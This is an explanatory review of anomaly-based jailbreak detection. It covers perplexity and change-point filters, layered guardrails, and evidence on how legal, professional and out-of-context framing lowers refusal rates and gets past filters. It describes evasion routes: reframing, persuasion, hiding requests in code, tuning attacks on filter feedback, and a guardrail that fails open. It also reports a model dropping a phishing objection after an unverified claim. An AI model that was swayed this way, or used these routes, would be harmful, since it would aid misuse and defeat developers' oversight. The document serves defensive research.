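# Can anomaly detectors catch jailbreaks hidden in legal or out-of-context framing?

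## First filters, second detectors and how they are scored

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a language model produce content its developer has forbidden. Developers train their models to refuse such requests, and many also run separate programs that check the prompt before the model answers, the answer before the user sees it, or both. Attackers respond by rewording their requests. A request that a filter would block on its own may get through when it is written into a contract clause, a consultant's brief or a passage on an unrelated subject.

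In anomaly detection, the defender describes what is normal and flags whatever departs from it, rather than describing what is dangerous. Banks have long looked for card fraud this way. Researchers now apply the idea to jailbreaks by measuring how unusual a prompt is in its wording, vocabulary, meaning or the internal state it produces in the model. They hope that a disguise will be detectable even when it hides the request.

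### The path of a prompt

When a user sends a question to a chatbot, software first splits the text into tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads. The first filter, a classifier that screens prompts for harmful content, then scores the prompt and blocks it if the score is too high. If the prompt passes, the second detector checks it for anomalies. The model then reads the prompt and either answers or, because of its training, refuses. Finally, an output check reads the answer, ideally alongside the prompt, and can stop it before the user receives the whole text.

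A detector can work on tokens or on numbers derived from them, such as embeddings and activations. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so that similar texts lie close together. NVIDIA's *NemoGuard JailbreakDetect*, a ready-made jailbreak detector, takes in an embedding of 768 numbers. Activations are the numbers a language model computes internally while reading a prompt. Inspecting them takes almost no extra compute because the model already computes them.

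Two large developers have published descriptions of pipelines that differ from this one in an important way. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic in which a classifier that uses very little compute monitors the model's activations throughout every exchange and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. In a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the first classifier escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, so about 94.5% got no closer look. The system as a whole flagged 0.05% for refusal.

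OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar arrangement. Fast classifiers pick out messages that touch on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower "safety reasoner" then classifies the response against a list of threats and blocks the worst responses. A message reaches the reasoner only if a fast classifier flags it.

In both designs, the later stage examines the prompts that the earlier stage flagged, mainly to clear false alarms. A second detector instead examines the prompts that the first filter let pass. The Anthropic and OpenAI stages also all look for dangerous subjects or harmful content rather than oddity. Some commercial software does check for oddity. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, the manual page for one part of its NeMo Guardrails library, describes an optional check based on perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text's tokens are under a language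 model. If the server that runs the check goes down, the library logs the failure but lets the request through without returning an error, so an operator who does not monitor the server may not notice that the check has stopped running.

### Two kinds of detector

A harm classifier learns from examples labelled harmful or harmless. Cunningham and colleagues trained theirs on exchanges labelled this way. A developer could skip the labelling by giving a reasoning model a written policy and asking it to judge each case, but OpenAI acknowledges in *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still do better than its own policy-reading model. Labels are expensive, and they cover only attacks already collected. Defenders have to keep adding examples because an attacker needs only one wording unlike anything in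 the training data.

That imbalance is the main argument for anomaly detectors in *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026). An anomaly detector learns only what benign prompts look like. Its builder collects a reference set of benign prompts and fits a statistical description to it. Each new prompt then receives an anomaly score, which measures how far it departs from the reference set. Ganguly and colleagues used about 40,000 safe prompts from three public collections of instructions and no harmful ones. In principle, such a detector needs no update when a new attack appears, provided the attack looks unusual. *Trust The Typical* argues that it must, because an adversarial prompt has to depart from the regularities of ordinary language to work. The detector's ability to catch new attacks without updates depends on that premise, which is weakest for fluent, well-written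 disguises.

The two kinds differ in their training data, and a method's mechanism can be a misleading guide to which kind it is. In *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, Qiu and Li (2026) build one set of reference points from harmful prompts and another from benign ones, then classify a prompt by its distance from these points. Their method is therefore a harm classifier, although its use of distances resembles anomaly detection.

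Other cases are mixed. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) presents MTK, a detector that follows a prompt through a model's layers and records, at each layer, how its nearest benign neighbours rank among stored examples. The part that flags outliers trains only on benign prompts. But *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) examined the code and reports that the released version stores 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts, so the score also draws on known attacks. How far a claim to detect unseen attacks holds depends on how much the detector's builder already knew about attacks.

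### Goal and framing

*Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) splits every prompt into a goal, which is what the prompt asks for, and a framing, which is how the request is presented. The distinction comes from research on human judgement, where people react differently to the same fact when it is given as "90% survival" than when it is given as "10% mortality".

Suppose three users share a harmless goal, learning how to get a red-wine stain out of a wool carpet. The first asks outright, which Farzam and colleagues call a null framing. The second writes as a letting agent's lawyer who is drafting the cleaning schedule of a lease and asks for the method as numbered obligations. The third asks for a lecture on the moons of Jupiter in which, halfway through, the speaker explains the carpet treatment. A complete answer to any of these requests would contain the same cleaning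 steps.

The lawyer's version is an example of legal framing, which presents a request as legal text, legal work or an authorised activity. The lecture is an example of out-of-context framing, which sets a request inside a subject or genre where it does not belong. Neither is suspicious in itself, since lawyers draft leases and people ask chatbots for strange lectures. Framing becomes a means of attack when it leads the model to answer a request it would refuse if asked outright. Farzam and colleagues represent this as a change in the weight the model gives to reasons for and against complying.

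The two framings should pose different problems for an anomaly detector. Carpets and Jupiter seldom appear in the same text, so the lecture contains a mismatch that a detector might measure. A well-made legal framing can be coherent throughout, since cleaning duties belong in a lease. It may be unusual only because few people write to chatbots in the style of a contract, in which case honest legal drafting would be unusual too.

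Farzam and colleagues built groups of prompts in which either the goal or the framing stays fixed while the other varies. Their detector, FrameShield, compares only the framing part of a new prompt's activations with a reference set of about 1,200 benign prompts. It is also a mixed case, because the component that separates framing from goal was trained on both jailbreaks and benign prompts.

### Thresholds, rates and AUROC

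An anomaly detector needs a threshold, the score above which it flags a prompt. Tehabsim and colleagues describe the usual way to set one. The operator decides what share of benign prompts the system may flag, scores a collection of benign prompts, and sets the threshold so that only that share scores above it. If the share is 5%, the threshold is the 95th percentile of the benign scores. FrameShield targets the same percentile, so it should flag about one benign prompt in twenty.

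At a given threshold, the detection rate (or true-positive rate) is the share of attacks flagged, and the false-alarm rate (or false-positive rate) is the share of benign prompts flagged. The table uses an invented example in which a first filter has let through 1,000 prompts, 50 of them attacks and 950 benign. Anomaly scores run from 0 to 1.

| Threshold | Attacks flagged (of 50) | Attacks missed | Benign prompts flagged (of 950) | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
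|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 30 | 19 | 40% | 2% |
| 0.7 | 35 | 15 | 95 | 70% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 45 | 5 | 285 | 90% | 30% |

Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms, which annoy people. The right row to choose depends on how much harm missed attacks and false alarms do. Attacks make up a far smaller share of real traffic than of this table, so a much larger share of flags will be false there.

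AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures the detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random benign prompt, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The 50 attacks and 950 benign prompts make 47,500 pairs. If the scores are spread evenly between the thresholds in the table, the attack scores higher in about 41,500 of those pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.87.

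Other summaries of the same invented detector look much worse. Ganguly and colleagues report the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of attacks. For this detector, that rate would be about 65%. Tehabsim and colleagues prefer to fix the false-alarm rate at 5%, or more strictly at 1%, and report the share of attacks caught. At 5%, this detector would catch about half. Readers comparing two papers therefore have to check which number each one gives.

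The gap can be far wider in practice. Tehabsim and colleagues tested MTK on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, against an attack family (a group of jailbreaks made by the same method) that adds an optimised string of text to a request. The AUROC was 0.918, but with the threshold set for 5% false alarms, MTK caught only 0.2% of the attacks, or one prompt in 500. A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss nearly every attack at a given threshold. If every attack scored higher than exactly 92% of benign prompts, the AUROC would be 0.92, but a threshold above 95% of benign scores would miss every attack.

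### Ordinary-looking attacks and odd-looking users

An anomaly detector misses harmful prompts that look ordinary. Its score measures distance from a reference set, and a dangerous request in plain, idiomatic prose may lie close to thousands of innocent ones. Tehabsim and colleagues traced how MTK scored the same attack family. On three of the four models they tested, the attacks had fewer malicious examples among their nearest benign neighbours than real benign prompts had, so by this measure the attacks looked more benign. The researchers conclude that MTK's outlier model responds to departure from a benign pattern, not to increasing malice.

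The opposite error is to flag benign prompts that look odd. NVIDIA warns that its perplexity checks, designed for English, raise significantly more false alarms on other languages and on computer code. *Trust The Typical* formally puts off-topic questions in the same out-of-distribution class as toxic text and adversarial prompts, so an honest question on an unfamiliar subject may count as out-of-distribution by definition. A paralegal's indemnity clause or a novelist's peculiar premise could also be flagged in this way.

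Harm classifiers also raise false alarms, though often for different people, such as toxicologists whose daily work sounds dangerous. *Path to Astra* (2026) says that OpenAI's safeguards may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including some that does not appear directly related to cybersecurity. A second detector adds its own false alarms to those of the first filter, so it is worth using only if it catches attacks that the filter missed.

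A second detector's detection rate on all attacks doesn't show how many it catches that the first filter misses. Suppose the first filter blocks 150 of 200 attacks, leaving 50. A second detector tested alone might catch 160 of the 200, or 80%. If those 160 include all 150 that the filter already blocked, the detector adds only ten catches, and its detection rate on the remaining 50 is 20%. In general, the share of attacks that gets past both checks equals the share the first filter misses multiplied by the share of those misses that the second detector also misses. Multiplying the two stand-alone miss rates gives the right answer only if the checks fail independently, and checks trained on similar data often do not. OpenAI says in its GPT-5.6 system card that it trains the model's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers to make their failures less alike.

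The headline results for T3 (the detector in *Trust The Typical*), FrameShield and MTK describe performance on whole collections of attacks, so they are only indirect evidence of what a second detector would add. An operator needs to know how many attacks the second detector catches among those the first filter missed, and at what false-alarm rate.

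## What gets past the first filter

A disguised request has to get past both the first filter and the model's own refusals, and either can stop an attack the other would miss. Most research on framing measures how often models refuse, while most research on filters uses attacks that have little to do with legal or professional wording, so an estimate of what reaches a second detector has to draw on both kinds of research.

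### How framing turns a refusal into an answer

Farzam and colleagues describe the model's choice to carry out a task as a weighted sum of the considerations for and against it. The goal fixes a payoff for each consideration, equal to its reward minus its penalty, and the framing sets how much weight each one gets. The model complies if the weighted sum of the payoffs is above a threshold acquired in training, which is written ω(F) · (r − b) > U, where r and b are the lists of rewards and penalties, ω(F) is the list of weights under framing F, and U is the threshold.

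In the invented example below, someone asks for something the developer has forbidden, first directly and then in a legal framing. The compliance threshold is 0.

| Consideration | Payoff (set by the goal) | Weight when asked outright | Weight in a legal framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness to the person's work | +4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| General value of the information | +2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Risk of harm to others | −6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
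| **Weighted sum** | | **−1.4** | **+1.6** |

When the person asks outright, the request scores 1.2 + 0.4 − 3.0 = −1.4, and the model refuses. The legal framing moves weight from harm to usefulness, although the person is asking for the same thing and the risk is still −6. The total rises to 2.4 + 0.4 − 1.2 = 1.6, and the model answers.

Framing can change the model's decision only when a request is neither harmless nor very harmful. If the request is harmless, so that the third payoff is 0, the totals are 1.6 and 2.8 and the model answers either way. If the third payoff is −20, the totals are −8.4 and −1.2 and it refuses either way. The weights are the same for both requests, so a detector that uses only the framing, as FrameShield tries to, would have difficulty distinguishing an honest lawyer from an impostor who uses the same words.

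The equation is a hypothesis that Farzam and colleagues adapted from theories of how people form attitudes, and they assumed its weights rather than measuring them. They also assumed that framing never changes the payoffs, which is doubtful for claims of permission. Probing a company's network is a crime unless the owner consents, so a true claim of permission lowers the actual penalty. A model isn't necessarily wrong to take such a claim into account, but it usually can't check whether the claim is true.

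Controlled experiments find that wording alone changes how often models comply. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) reports on 126,000 conversations with the reasoning models Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Each conversation asked for help making one of six regulated substances. Half the prompts used one of seven classic persuasion techniques, and the other half were controls of similar length, tone and context. Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. It rose in all 21 pairings of model and technique, and 19 of those increases were statistically significant. Appeals to authority, probably the technique closest to legal framing, raised compliance from 25% to 35%. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* highlights a case in which changing only who was supposedly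 asking raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance from 6% to 66%.

That 16-point average comes from borderline requests, about substances that the models sometimes refused to help with and sometimes didn't. In the weighted sum, those requests were already near the compliance threshold, where a small change in weights has the most effect. Compliance may change much less for requests that models almost always refuse. Meincke and colleagues also caution that each technique's effect varied with its wording, so their results are not a ranking of techniques.

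*Trivial Prompt Reframing Bypasses Safety Guardrails in Google's MedGemma-4B* (2026) tested professional framing more directly, though only on one small open model. It compared several ways of wording the same medical requests. The baseline wording succeeded 29.0% of the time, compared with 53.1% when the request was presented as an educational task and 43.7% when it was presented as a professional consultation. Blunt commands to comply succeeded about 32% of the time, which was not a statistically significant difference from the baseline. If the pattern holds elsewhere, it is a problem for anomaly detectors, because the most successful framings made the request look legitimate.

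### Six filters against ten attacks

Neither experiment isolates what a separate filter would have stopped. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tested models and filters together. They merged five public benchmarks, removed prompts that overlapped in meaning, and paired each of the remaining 417 harmful prompts, which covered ten kinds of misuse, with a benign prompt on the same topic. They then tested ten published attacks on five open-weight models, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, all from 2023 and 2024, though not every attack on every model. Some attacks optimise a prompt with an algorithm or have a second language model rewrite it. Others hide the request in a nested scenario or in code, and one escalates gradually over several turns, but none of the ten uses a legal framing.

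The six filters also work differently. OpenAI's Moderation API and Meta's LlamaGuard are harm classifiers. PromptGuard and InjecGuard look for signs of manipulation, such as injected instructions. GradSafe looks for patterns in a model's gradients, the signals used to adjust it during training. The sixth is o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that the researchers used as a detector without training it for the job.

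For each combination, the researchers counted the attack prompts the filter flagged at the input, the answers it flagged at the output, and the attempts that passed both checks. The table shows the attack closest to a change of framing, which rewrites the request and sets it inside another scenario. This attack succeeded 76% of the time against GPT-4o with no filter. The first two columns of results show how each filter handled prompts with no jailbreak applied.

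| Filter | Plain harmful prompts flagged | Benign prompts flagged | Reframed prompts flagged | Answers flagged | Attempts that passed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation API | 77% | 5% | 29% | 57% | 39% |
| LlamaGuard | 96% | 6% | 90% | 93% | 3% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% | 100% | 28% | 0% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 85% | 98% | 5% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 3% | reads prompts only | 97% |
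| o3 | 99% | 14% | 97% | 97% | 1% |

The disguise hurt some filters far more than others. GradSafe flagged 97% of plain harmful prompts but only 3% of reframed ones, and OpenAI's API fell from 77% to 29%. LlamaGuard lost just six points. InjecGuard improved from 47% to 85%, probably because it is built to recognise manipulation and detected the disguise itself. Anomaly detectors similarly depend on the disguise making a prompt easier to detect.

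Requests hidden in code produced even wider gaps. Across the seven models, GradSafe flagged none of these prompts, OpenAI's API flagged between 1% and 10%, LlamaGuard flagged between 35% and 56%, and o3 flagged at least 97%.

Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack they tested. PromptGuard satisfies this claim trivially, because it also flagged every benign prompt, which would have made the system useless. o3 supports it better, letting fewer than 5% of attempts through both checks in most cases. But o3 flagged 14% of benign prompts, and each exchange took about seven seconds and cost about one US cent. LlamaGuard took 0.03 seconds and flagged 6% of benign prompts. An operator who picks one affordable filter doesn't get the protection of the best of the six tested.

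The false-alarm rates come from a hard test in which every benign prompt shares a topic with a harmful one. The filters wrongly flagged prompts such as historical questions about bombs and about the Nazi party. Ordinary traffic contains fewer such questions, so it would probably set off fewer false alarms.

The share of attempts that passed both checks also needs care, because it includes attempts that the model refused. On Qwen2.5-7B, 27% of one attack's attempts passed both of OpenAI's checks, even though the attack never produced a harmful answer. Some figures in the published tables cannot be right. In one case, a filter is listed as flagging 97% of prompts at the input while 25% of attempts pass both checks, when at most 3% could. The large gaps between filters are probably real because they appear across many models, but small differences deserve little weight.

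The attackers in the main experiment did not take the filters into account. When the researchers let one automated attack use verdicts from OpenAI's filter as feedback, its success rate against that filter rose from 28.4% to 88.3%.

### Claims of permission in real use

Attackers outside the laboratory often use simpler methods. *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026), from Cisco's threat-research group Talos, analyzed prompt logs that suspected criminals, bug hunters and security testers had left on machines running AI coding tools. Talos found no sophisticated encoding in the logs. Unsupported claims of permission or ownership were often enough to get help from the tools.

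In one case close to legal framing, the operator of a bulk-mail system argued with a model about whether a campaign was lawful. The model first objected that the messages bordered on phishing, but withdrew the objection after the operator made a single unverified statement about where the addresses came from. It also added a justification that the operator had not offered. In the terms of Farzam and colleagues, the operator's statement changed the weights and, had it been true, would have changed the payoffs too.

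In other logs, models refused. Some replies included requests for written proof that a security test was authorised, and one cited the US law against unauthorised computer access. The same operator could be refused in one conversation and helped in the next. The logs show that bare claims can work, but Talos gives no rates, so it's unclear how often. The logs also come only from people who left them behind, and they mostly record the decisions of models rather than of separate filters.

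Studies that count refusals disagree about whether a claim of permission helps. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), four models carried out 400 simulated break-ins that the prompts described as authorised tests, and repeating the claim once was enough to overcome any refusal. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found the opposite pattern in requests from people defending computer systems. When requests contained security-sensitive keywords, models refused 50.0% of those that stated an authorisation and 28.7% of those that did not. Defenders may have mentioned their authorisation mainly for sensitive tasks, which would account for some of the gap, but the statement clearly did not ensure compliance. The models in *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026) rejected bare claims to be their developer. Whether a claim of permission helps or hurts seems to depend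 on the model, the task and what exactly the user claims.

These mixed results matter for a second detector because honest users make the same claims as attackers. Cisco Talos often could not tell whether someone was testing a client's systems or had invented the client to get the model to cooperate. One apparently legitimate researcher had given the model a file listing the systems in and out of scope, the types of flaw that didn't count and the payment for each grade of finding. That file reads far more like a contract than the attackers' short assertions do, so a detector that treated contractual language as suspicious might well flag this researcher before it flagged the attackers.

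Attackers can also hide instructions in legal-looking text inside a document. *Abusing Legal Disclaimers to Trigger Prompt Injections*, a 2025 report by Pangea, which sells guardrails, found that such instructions misled several models, while others resisted them in every test.

### No separate score for legal framing

No published study appears to measure legal framing as a separate attack family, with its own success and detection rates. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, the benchmark most likely to have done so, covers eight categories of attack, including "Content Framing & Deception", where legal framing would presumably belong. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) implemented an attack from that category but left it out of the results because of a limitation in their automated evaluator.

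Their other eleven attacks raised the share of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65% across eight open-weight models. Role play and prompt templates were among the most effective. Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without one. Maple and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that a model may refuse because it recognises the form of a jailbreak, whatever the prompt asks for. A second detector would then partly duplicate what the model already does.

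Finer classifications don't have a separate class for legal framing either. *SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt-injection attacks, divides the MLCommons framing category into fiction, tasks embedded in other tasks, text disguised as a document, and appeals to commitment. A forged contract might count as a disguised document. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorts jailbreaks into seven families, none of them specific to legal framing. In the red-teaming challenge it analyses, participants used benign context framing alone more often than any other technique, and it was the only one that succeeded at least once on each of the nine tasks. Legal framing is arguably a special case of this technique, but the published counts don't list it separately.

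Two other projects are related to this question. *ExpGuard* (2026) covers the moderation of harmful questions about law, such as how to exploit a legal loophole, but the law is the subject of those questions rather than a disguise for another request. *Beyond Refusal* (2026) has a design that would suit this question well, varying a statement of authorisation separately from the amount of security vocabulary while keeping the rest of the prompt fixed. However, it measures how well models locate and classify flaws in code, not whether a disguised request gets past a filter.

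For now, role play and persuasion are the nearest substitutes for legal framing, though both are imperfect. Role play is often recognizable by its characters and invented settings, whereas a legal framing can read like ordinary office work. A detector may therefore do better on role play than it would on legal framing.

### The selection effect

A first filter changes both the number and the kinds of attacks that remain. Because of this selection effect, a second detector's score on a full collection of attacks can be a poor guide to how useful it is against those the first filter misses.

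In Xin and colleagues' results for GPT-4o, LlamaGuard flagged 39% of the prompts that hid a request in code and 95% of those that escalated over several turns. If it were the first filter for 100 attacks of each kind, 61 of those hidden in code and 5 of those that escalate would get past it at these rates. The share of attacks hidden in code would rise from 50% before the filter to 92% after it.

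Adding GradSafe to LlamaGuard would help little. GradSafe catches 97 of the 200 attacks (about 49%), all of them escalating attacks, but it can catch at most 5 of the 66 that LlamaGuard missed (8%). Adding InjecGuard would help much more. It catches 146 of the 200 attacks (73%). Because it flagged every request hidden in code, it catches at least 61 of the 66 that LlamaGuard missed (92%).

A score on all attacks can therefore misstate how useful a detector is as a second check. The score is too high when both checks are weak against the same attacks, and too low when the second is strong where the first is weak. Anomaly detectors could plausibly do well on requests hidden in code or another strange format, since the format looks odd even though a harm classifier may miss the request. Coherent legal framings are harder to catch because they can soften the wording that a harm classifier relies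 on without adding anything odd. A detector's score on a standard collection full of conspicuous prompts will probably overstate how well it catches these framings.

The model's own refusals then screen out more attacks. Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B resisted most of the attacks better than the other open models. But Xin and colleagues report that when an attack on one of them succeeded, the prompt and the answer tended to be harder for filters to detect. As models get better at refusing, the attacks that still work may become harder for every other check to detect.

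LlamaGuard, as the first filter, would pass about 94% of the benign prompts in Xin and colleagues' collection, but only 10% of the reframed attacks on GPT-4o. If 10,000 benign prompts and 100 of those attacks arrived, 9,400 benign prompts and 10 attacks would reach the second detector. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the second detector would flag 470 benign prompts and catch at most 10 attacks.

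## Token statistics: how surprising is the text?

The simplest anomaly detectors measure how well a language model predicts a prompt's tokens, without analyzing what the prompt means. They take little compute because a model already makes these predictions as it processes the prompt. NVIDIA's optional perplexity check is one example.

### Perplexity and windowed perplexity

At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that token. A loss of 3 means a probability of about 5%, and a loss of 9 means about 1 in 8,100.

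Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss:

PPL = exp( −(1/n) · [log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ] )

Here n is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability the model assigned to a token given all the tokens before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

An average over the whole prompt can hide a short odd stretch. Suppose an attacker adds 20 garbled tokens, with a mean loss of 9, to 80 fluent tokens with a mean loss of 3. The overall mean is (80 × 3 + 20 × 9) / 100 = 4.2, which gives a perplexity of about 67. The fluent part alone would score about 20, but a harmless message containing a few lines of code could easily reach 67 too. Windowed perplexity avoids this problem by computing the perplexity of each short stretch and keeping the highest value. A window that falls wholly inside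 the garbled text scores exp(9), or about 8,100.

A fluent legal paragraph with a mean loss of 2.5 would have a perplexity of about 12, so it would look more ordinary than the chat. A filter that flags high perplexity would flag the chat first.

### Filters built for garbled text

Researchers proposed these filters in 2023, soon after the publication of GCG, an algorithm that searches for a string of tokens that makes a model comply with a forbidden request when appended to it. These strings usually look like gibberish. *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) used GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to score about 1,400 prompts containing such strings, and nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000.

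Some benign prompts had perplexities ten times higher than those of the attacks. Many of these prompts were very short, and others contained foreign words, mathematics, code or misspellings. Since a suffix makes an attack prompt long, Alon and Kamfonas trained a small classifier on both perplexity and length. In their test set, it caught 355 of 359 garbled-suffix attacks but none of the 23 handwritten jailbreaks, which had perplexities similar to those of regular text.

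In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) introduced the windowed version, with windows of ten tokens. They set the threshold at the highest score of any prompt in a collection of plain harmful requests, so none of those requests could trigger the filter, which was meant to detect the suffix rather than the harm. The filter caught practically every garbled suffix on five models. It also flagged about 9% of ordinary instructions, with rates from 2% to 16% depending on the scoring model. Jain and colleagues considered dropping one benign query in ten untenable and suggested sending flagged prompts to other defences instead.

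Later attack methods had to account for these filters. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) describes low perplexity as a de facto constraint that attacks must now satisfy. It also notes that perplexities from different language models are not comparable, so an operator cannot reuse a GPT-2 threshold of 1,000 with another model.

### Detection rates on a wider range of attacks

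Tehabsim and colleagues used windowed perplexity as a baseline when comparing detectors. The table shows its results with thresholds set on real users' prompts. The last column is calculated from the published averages and excludes the one suffix family for which they list separate results.

| Model | Mean AUROC, 12 families | Mean detection at 1% false alarms | Mean detection at 5% false alarms | Suffix family, at 5% | Other 11 families, at 5% |
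|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.57 | 17% | 25% | 100% | 18% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.60 | 16% | 23% | 100% | 16% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.59 | 12% | 21% | 100% | 14% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.52 | 9% | 12% | 25% | 11% |

Flagging prompts at random would catch 5% of attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate, so the detector does two to four times better than chance on the other eleven families. This probably overstates how well it detects fluent attacks, because one of the eleven families also relies on optimised suffixes. None of the twelve families uses a legal framing.

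On Llama-3-8B, MTK missed almost all of the suffix family in the table, while windowed perplexity caught all of it, even at 1% false alarms. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore call windowed perplexity a useful complementary signal despite its poor averages. On Vicuna-7B, it caught 25% of the family at both false-alarm rates, apparently because a quarter of the prompts score far above the benign range and the rest score inside it.

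With a badly chosen threshold, a perplexity filter can miss even garbled text. *SoK*, a 2025 survey of jailbreak guardrails (not the prompt-injection survey with the same short title), tested a filter on whole-prompt perplexity against nine attack families on Llama-3-8B. The filter let through every prompt in eight of the families and 62% of the garbled-suffix prompts. The attacks' average success rate was 23.7% without the filter and 23.9% with it. The survey set the threshold at the highest perplexity in a set of plain harmful requests, the same rule Jain and colleagues used, and a single odd request in such a set can make the threshold too high to catch attacks. The filter also had the lowest false-alarm rate of the 13 guardrail configurations compared, as one would expect when a filter flags so few prompts.

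Perplexity filters did poorly on fluent attacks in these studies. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026), a perplexity filter flagged none of the 100 fluent jailbreaks at any of five thresholds, because the prompts scored at or below the benign range. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that, for instructions hidden in emails, perplexity thresholds worked extremely well on unreadable attacks but poorly on readable ones.

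### Why legal prose scores low

Lawyers deliberately reuse clauses that courts have already interpreted, and contracts of the same type share definitions, order and long runs of identical wording. A language model that has read many contracts can often guess the next word of a standard clause, so the loss is low. In the letting agent's version of the carpet question, the numbered obligations, the defined terms and the phrases that introduce exceptions would lower the average loss. The words about wool and red wine are a small part of the text, and they aren't surprising in a cleaning schedule.

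The mean loss of 2.5 in the example above is invented, and real values depend on the scoring model. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), a study of detecting machine-written text, describes GPT-2 as heavily English-centric, with less varied training data than a rival model and less stable estimates for other languages. A lease in Portuguese might therefore score high under GPT-2 even if it hides no jailbreak.

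A filter that flagged prompts with unusually low perplexity would catch some formulaic framings, but it would also flag everyone who pastes in a tenancy agreement, a software licence or a standard letter to ask what it means. These people are the main honest users of legal text, and their prompts would often contain more boilerplate than an attacker's because they include the whole document.

Out-of-context framing should be easier to detect because an abrupt change of topic is hard to predict, but the loss rises only briefly. When a prompt jumps from Jupiter's moons to carpet cleaning, the first words about carpets have a high loss. The model predicts each token from everything before it, so after a sentence or so, further text about carpets is easier to predict and the loss falls back. If three tokens at the jump have a loss of 9 and the other 97 have a loss of 3, the whole prompt has a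 perplexity of 24. The worst ten-token window has a perplexity of about 122, but an unusual surname that splits into three tokens with the same losses would produce the same figure.

### Changes of register within a prompt

Even if the legal text lowers the average perplexity, the request inside it may be in a different register, so a detector could look for the place where the writing changes. Windowed perplexity does this only crudely, because it depends only on the most surprising stretch and misses a smaller change that lasts longer.

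Change-point detection is better suited to the task. One standard method, CUSUM, keeps a running sum of each token's loss minus a baseline, and resets the sum to zero whenever it would turn negative. The detector flags the prompt if the sum passes a threshold. The table applies CUSUM to five invented 100-token prompts, with a baseline of 3. Chat tokens have a loss of 3 and legal tokens 2.5 unless the table gives another figure.

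| Prompt | Whole-prompt perplexity | Highest ten-token window | Peak of running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat with a rare three-token surname (loss 9) | 24 | 122 | 18 |
| Chat ending in 20 garbled tokens (loss 9) | 67 | 8,103 | 120 |
| Chat ending in 40 fluent but slightly odd tokens (loss 4) | 30 | 55 | 40 |
| Legal text ending in a 15-token request in chat style (loss 3.5) | 14 | 33 | 7.5 |
| Legal text throughout | 12 | 12 | 0 |

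A window threshold low enough to catch the fluent suffix would also flag the surname. The running sum scores the suffix higher than the surname, because 40 slightly odd tokens add up to more than three very odd ones. But it barely rises when the prompt changes from legal text to chat, because the change only returns the loss to about its usual level. Taking the baseline from the prompt's legal opening (2.5 instead of 3) would raise the sum's peak from 7.5 to 15, which is still lower than the surname's peak.

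In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) tested perplexity detection on 1,012 attacks with optimised suffixes, many of them made to read fluently. They chose 1,012 benign prompts to match the perplexity of the most fluent attacks, which ensured that whole-prompt perplexity would perform at about chance (AUROC 0.46 to 0.51 on six models). The best windowed version reached 0.77 to 0.91, depending on the model, and their change-point detector reached 0.82 to 0.91.

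Their main detector sums entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its guesses about the next token. It takes its baseline from the system prompt, the operator's fixed instructions to the model. They also tested token loss, the quantity behind perplexity, on Llama-2-7B. The running sum of losses had an AUROC of 0.92, against 0.78 for a detector that used only the highest single loss. With entropy, the figures were 0.88 and 0.71. Adding up small deviations improved detection much more than the choice of signal did. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) finds that safe prompts and jailbreaks have similar average entropy, but that the trend from token to token differs.

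At the threshold that gave the entropy detector its best balance of precision and detection on Llama-2-7B, about a fifth of the prompts it flagged were benign. Since the test used equal numbers of attacks and benign prompts, the detector wrongly flagged roughly 20% of the benign prompts, which were chosen to be difficult.

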